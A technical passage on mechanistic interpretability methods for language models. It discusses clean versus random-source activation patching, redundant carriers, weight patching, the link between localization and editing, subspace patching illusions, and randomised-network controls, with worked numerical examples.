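Networks often have more than one route to the same answer. Suppose the clean state holds the result of the arithmetic, but later layers can also compute it from the prompt. A clean patch repairs the answer by supplying the result, and a random vector repairs it by removing the hijack so that later layers can compute the result again. Backup heads, which take over when an experimenter disables the usual ones, can also provide a second route, though they only partly replace what was lost. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backups restored about 70% of the lost contribution. If clean content adds 3 to the margin between the right and wrong answers, and backups restore 2.1 when it is missing, the two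 sources differ by only 0.9, which may change few answers.

The follow-up test blocks the second route for both clean and random sources, either by disabling the backup heads or by stopping later layers from attending to the problem. If clean states still repair the answer and random vectors no longer do, the clean states carried the result. The test works best with one-token answers, because a model needs access to the problem to write out a full solution.

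The content may also span several tokens. If a repair needs clean states both at the numbers in the problem and at the last token, patching a clean state at the last token alone may do no better than patching in noise. The experimenter can patch the whole group of tokens, once from the clean run and once with random vectors. They should expand the group a few tokens at a time, because patching every token nearly replays the clean run.

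A clean state may hold the right content but not fit the failing context, because it comes from a prompt without a riddle and the later layers must combine it with keys and values from a prompt that has one. A better-matched donor state would come from a prompt that adds a harmless riddle of similar length to the same problem and that the model answers correctly. If this state outperforms random vectors where the original clean state only tied with them, the mismatch probably explains the tie.

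A high recovery floor leaves less room for a difference. Suppose noise repairs a share $f$ of cases, and the clean state repairs the same cases plus a share $c$ of the rest. The source contrast is then

$$D = (1-f)\,c$$

With $c$ at 20%, the contrast is 19 points if the floor is 5%, but only 11.6 points if the floor is 42%. To lower the floor, the experimenter can try five random vectors on each case, keep only the cases that none of the five repairs, and compare the clean source with new random vectors on those cases. The vectors must be new because the first five, by selection, repair none of these cases.

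The recovery rate may also be too coarse to detect a partial effect. Tai's continuous score clearly separated the sources on eight few-shot cases, so it would be worth running on the puzzle cases too. Finally, the sample may be too small, as with Qwen's 22 few-shot cases, in which case only more cases and more random vectors will help.

Experiments on correct runs give more direct evidence against a site. In Tai's check on 20 puzzle problems, replacing Llama's own clean state with one fixed clean state spoiled none of the correct runs. The true failure rate is therefore probably below 14%, so Llama's answers seldom depended on the problem's own content at that token and layer. That content could still have been there if the model used a copy from elsewhere instead.

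### Redundant carriers

Redundancy can also do the opposite and give the clean source a large lead at several sites, none of which the model depends on alone. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a simplified network in a paper dated July 2026. The network's decision is the sign of a score

$$s(x) = s_0(x) + \sum_i \beta_i\,\alpha_i(x)$$

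where each term in the sum is the contribution of one component, or carrier, and $s_0$ is the contribution of everything else. Let $A$ be the clean run, with a positive score, and $B$ the failing run, with a negative one. Copying carrier $i$ from $A$ into $B$ changes the score by $\beta_i(\alpha_i(A)-\alpha_i(B))$. Removing the carrier from $B$ changes it by $-\beta_i\,\alpha_i(B)$. The first change depends on the difference between the runs and the second on the failing run alone, so neither limits the other.

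Khemais's example works for any number of carriers from two upwards. With three, it gives:

| Run | Everything else | Carrier 1 | Carrier 2 | Carrier 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Failing | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Failing, carrier 1 patched | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Failing, carrier 1 removed | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Because the carriers are identical, patching any one of them flips the decision, but removing any one does not. Khemais removes carriers by editing weights, but also proves that for a single component this is equivalent to changing its output during the run, so removal acts like a zero source. The clean source repairs the answer at all three sites and the zero source at none. A researcher who tested only carrier 1 would therefore see a perfect contrast between the two sources and might conclude that the computation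 was only there.

The same model can produce a tie. If everything else contributes 1.2 instead of 0.5, the failing score is −0.3. Patching carrier 1 raises it to 1.2 and removing the carrier raises it to 0.2, so both repair the answer even though the carrier contributes 1 to the clean run. The scores themselves still differ. Subtracting the two changes gives

$$s_{\text{clean patch}} - s_{\text{removed}} = \beta_i\,\alpha_i(A)$$

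which is exactly what the carrier contributes in the clean run. In this model, a tie in the continuous score would show that the carrier contributes nothing there, while a tie in repaired answers would not.

Real networks follow this only roughly, because a patch also changes what later components compute. Khemais shows that removing an attention head generally changes the output of the MLP in the same layer, which takes the head's output as part of its input. In small transformers trained on a synthetic task, the simplified model predicted behaviour less well as this interaction grew, with a rank correlation of −0.83 over 39 ablations. Overwriting a whole residual state changes the input of every later layer at that token, so it departs further from the simplified model's assumptions.

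### What a clean-source advantage leaves open

In Llama's few-shot audit, the repair rate at layer 16 was 18 points higher with clean states than with random vectors. Any of the 17 layers up to that point could have produced the useful part of the clean state, so this result does not show that the computation happened at layer 16. The computation could also have happened at another token, with attention moving the result to the last token.

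Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching the residual stream first, then single heads and MLPs, and finally using path patching, which lets a patched component affect only one chosen later component. Suppose patching head A changes the output. The head may act only through MLP B, or it may act on the output directly while B amplifies the effect. The results of ordinary patching look the same in both cases, but path patching finds a direct connection from A to the output only in the second.

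Even a single head may only be passing on what an earlier component computed. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, proposed a method in April 2026 for finding where a signal originates. They compare a base model with a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, give both the same input, and copy one component's weights from the tuned model into the base model. Their score $F$ is the similarity between a model's internal state at a chosen layer and a direction associated with following the instruction. The effect of component $c$ is

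$$E_w(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F(M_{\text{base}}^{(c)},x)-F(M_{\text{base}},x)}{F(M_{\text{tuned}},x)-F(M_{\text{base}},x)}\right]$$

where $M_{\text{base}}^{(c)}$ is the base model with the tuned weights for $c$. They also patch the component's activation, again on the same input, and score the result in the same way.

Suppose fine-tuning taught head A to write an instruction signal, and head B, whose weights did not change, passes it on. Patching B's activation restores the signal, so B looks important. Patching B's weights changes nothing, because B has the same weights in both models. Patching A's weights makes the base model write the signal, which B then passes on. Sun and colleagues combine activation and weight patching and describe a sequence in which shallow-layer components produce the signal, middle-layer heads gather and route it, and later components turn it into output.

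They call the shallow components only candidate sources, and only relative to the chosen pair of models. A skill that both models have produces no difference to patch. Testing one component at a time can also miss changes that have an effect only in combination, and for attention heads the method leaves out the key and value weights. Tai's clean and failing runs use the same weights, so weight patching would need a second model, perhaps one trained to ignore riddles. It would then test where the ability to ignore riddles comes from, not where the arithmetic does. Copying weights also disturbs the model, so a random weight change of the same size would be a sensible control.

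### Where a fact seems to be and where an edit works

Sun and colleagues also use their scores to decide how to merge models, and count the good results as further support for the locations they found. Such support calls for caution. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the place where patching restores a fact is also the best place to change it. They traced the MLP layers for 652 facts that GPT-J knew, using Meng and colleagues' method of adding noise and restoring clean states. They then changed the weights of one layer to make the model give a false answer, using ROME, an editing method that Meng's group had based on such tracing results.

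The tracing results barely predicted where an edit would succeed. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). Across nine layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These figures partly reflect a ceiling effect, because ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible change in every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more for tracing to explain, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

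They still think tracing shows where a run carries information about a fact, but they treat where to intervene to change the answer as a different question. Successful repairs at a site are therefore weak evidence that the site held the missing content, even before a source control shows that a random vector repairs the answer equally well.

### Patches that open a dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, November 2023) offers an explanation of how an intervention can work in a place the model does not normally use. It studies patches that replace only one direction of a state.

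Their toy network turns a number $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which is $x$. The first value has no effect on the output. The second would have an effect but is always zero, so it is dormant. Take a run with $x=1$ and patch in a donor with $x=5$ along the direction halfway between the first two values:

1. The hidden states are $(1,0,1)$ in the run and $(5,0,5)$ in the donor.
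2. The states differ by 4 in the first value, and the patch spreads this difference over the first two, adding $(2,2,0)$.
3. The patched state is $(3,2,1)$, so the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$.

The output matches the donor's, even though the third value, which normally carries the number, has not changed. Patching the first or second value alone would have had no effect.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary sentences. They patched in states from the same sentence with the names in the opposite order, aiming to make the model choose the wrong name. They used an algorithm to search for the most effective direction at the last token, once in the MLP of layer 8 and once in the residual stream after that layer. In the table, 100% means the average preference for the right name has disappeared.

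| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Best direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part the MLP's output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that key later heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

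The MLP direction had a large effect, even though patching the whole MLP had no effect in the intended sense. Most of the direction's effect depended on a part that cannot influence the output by itself. The second row also shows that a coarse score can hide a lot.

The same mechanism may explain the editing results. Makelov and colleagues show that a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to intervening along one MLP direction. When they removed the part of that direction that does not affect the MLP's output, the intervention lost almost all its effect. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that does not store the fact.

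Tai's patches replace the whole residual state at a layer and token, so none of the old state remains there to combine with the new one. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to the problem because everything earlier layers write at a token passes through it. A random source could still activate a dormant pathway, because a random vector has some component along almost every direction, including ones that real states never use. If so, clean and random vectors could repair the same number of answers through different mechanisms.

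Two months later, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that real states naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction can have a large ignored part. They apply the removal test to the toy network's third hidden value, which carries the number. With the ignored part removed, their patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject the correct hidden value.

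That calculation leaves the direction shorter than unit length, but the patching formula requires a unit vector. Rescaling it makes the loss smaller, not larger as Wu and colleagues write. The rescaled direction is $(0,2,1)/\sqrt{5}$, and patching along it gives the state $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and the output $3.2 + 1.8 = 5$. The third value therefore passes the test. So does the direction that uses the dormant pathway, because a network with a single output has only one direction that matters, and removing the ignored part always leaves that one. The toy network therefore cannot settle the dispute. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that its labels are artificial, since rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles of the directions.

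Wu and colleagues also question the GPT-2 evidence. GPT-2 solves 91.6% of these sentences, so they interpret a patch that flips at most 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that half the logit difference is a lot for one component, because several components usually contribute. Makelov and colleagues' stronger evidence is that patching the whole MLP did not help, and that they found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. Finding an effective direction therefore cannot show what the trained MLP has learned.

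### Several sufficient causes and randomised networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, first posted in December 2025, treats these subspace effects and self-repair as cases of one problem, overdetermination, where several causes are each enough to produce the same behaviour. The paper's smallest example copies an input $X$, which is 0 or 1, into two nodes, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Circuits with only $A$, only $B$, or both all reproduce the behaviour perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit does not decide between $A$ and $B$, because they are interchangeable.

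Further interventions rule out every circuit except the one with both nodes. Setting $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0 makes the network output 1, but the circuit with only $B$ would output 0, so it is wrong. The same test on $B$ rules out the circuit with only $A$. In a large network, however, researchers do not know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. The effect of a particular patch is well defined, but a large effect does not identify the patched component as the mechanism's location.

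The paper also proposes repeating the whole analysis on networks with the same architecture but random weights. If $T$ measures how well an explanation fits, and $B$ random networks give the values $T_1, \dots, T_B$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{observed}}\}}{B+1}$$

The paper tested this on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from hidden states. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer of the language model BERT, but they weren't significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised versions of the model. Probes for parts of speech were significantly better only at the middle layers. Much of the information was already in the token embeddings, and the random layers preserved it.

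This control differs from a random source in what it randomises and therefore in what it tests:

| | Random source | Randomised network |
|---|---|---|
| Random part | The inserted vector | The weights |
| Kept the same | Trained network, site and cases | Architecture, inputs and method of analysis |
| Question | Would noise repair as many answers at this site? | Would the method find a location in a network that has learned nothing? |

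A trained network can pass the second test but fail the first. For example, its clean recovery might peak far more strongly at one layer than that of any randomised network, while random vectors repair as many answers at that layer as clean activations do.

Full randomisation does not suit Tai's experiments, because a network with random weights solves no arithmetic problems and so provides no clean runs to patch from. The paper lists milder options, including randomising a single block, using partly trained versions of the network, and randomly rotating the hidden states. Randomly rotating a single clean state is equivalent to replacing it with a random vector of the same length. Applying the same rotation to the clean states of all the problems also preserves the angles between them. If the original states repair more answers than the rotated ones, their advantage depends on their orientation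 relative to the network's weights, not only on their lengths and the angles between them.
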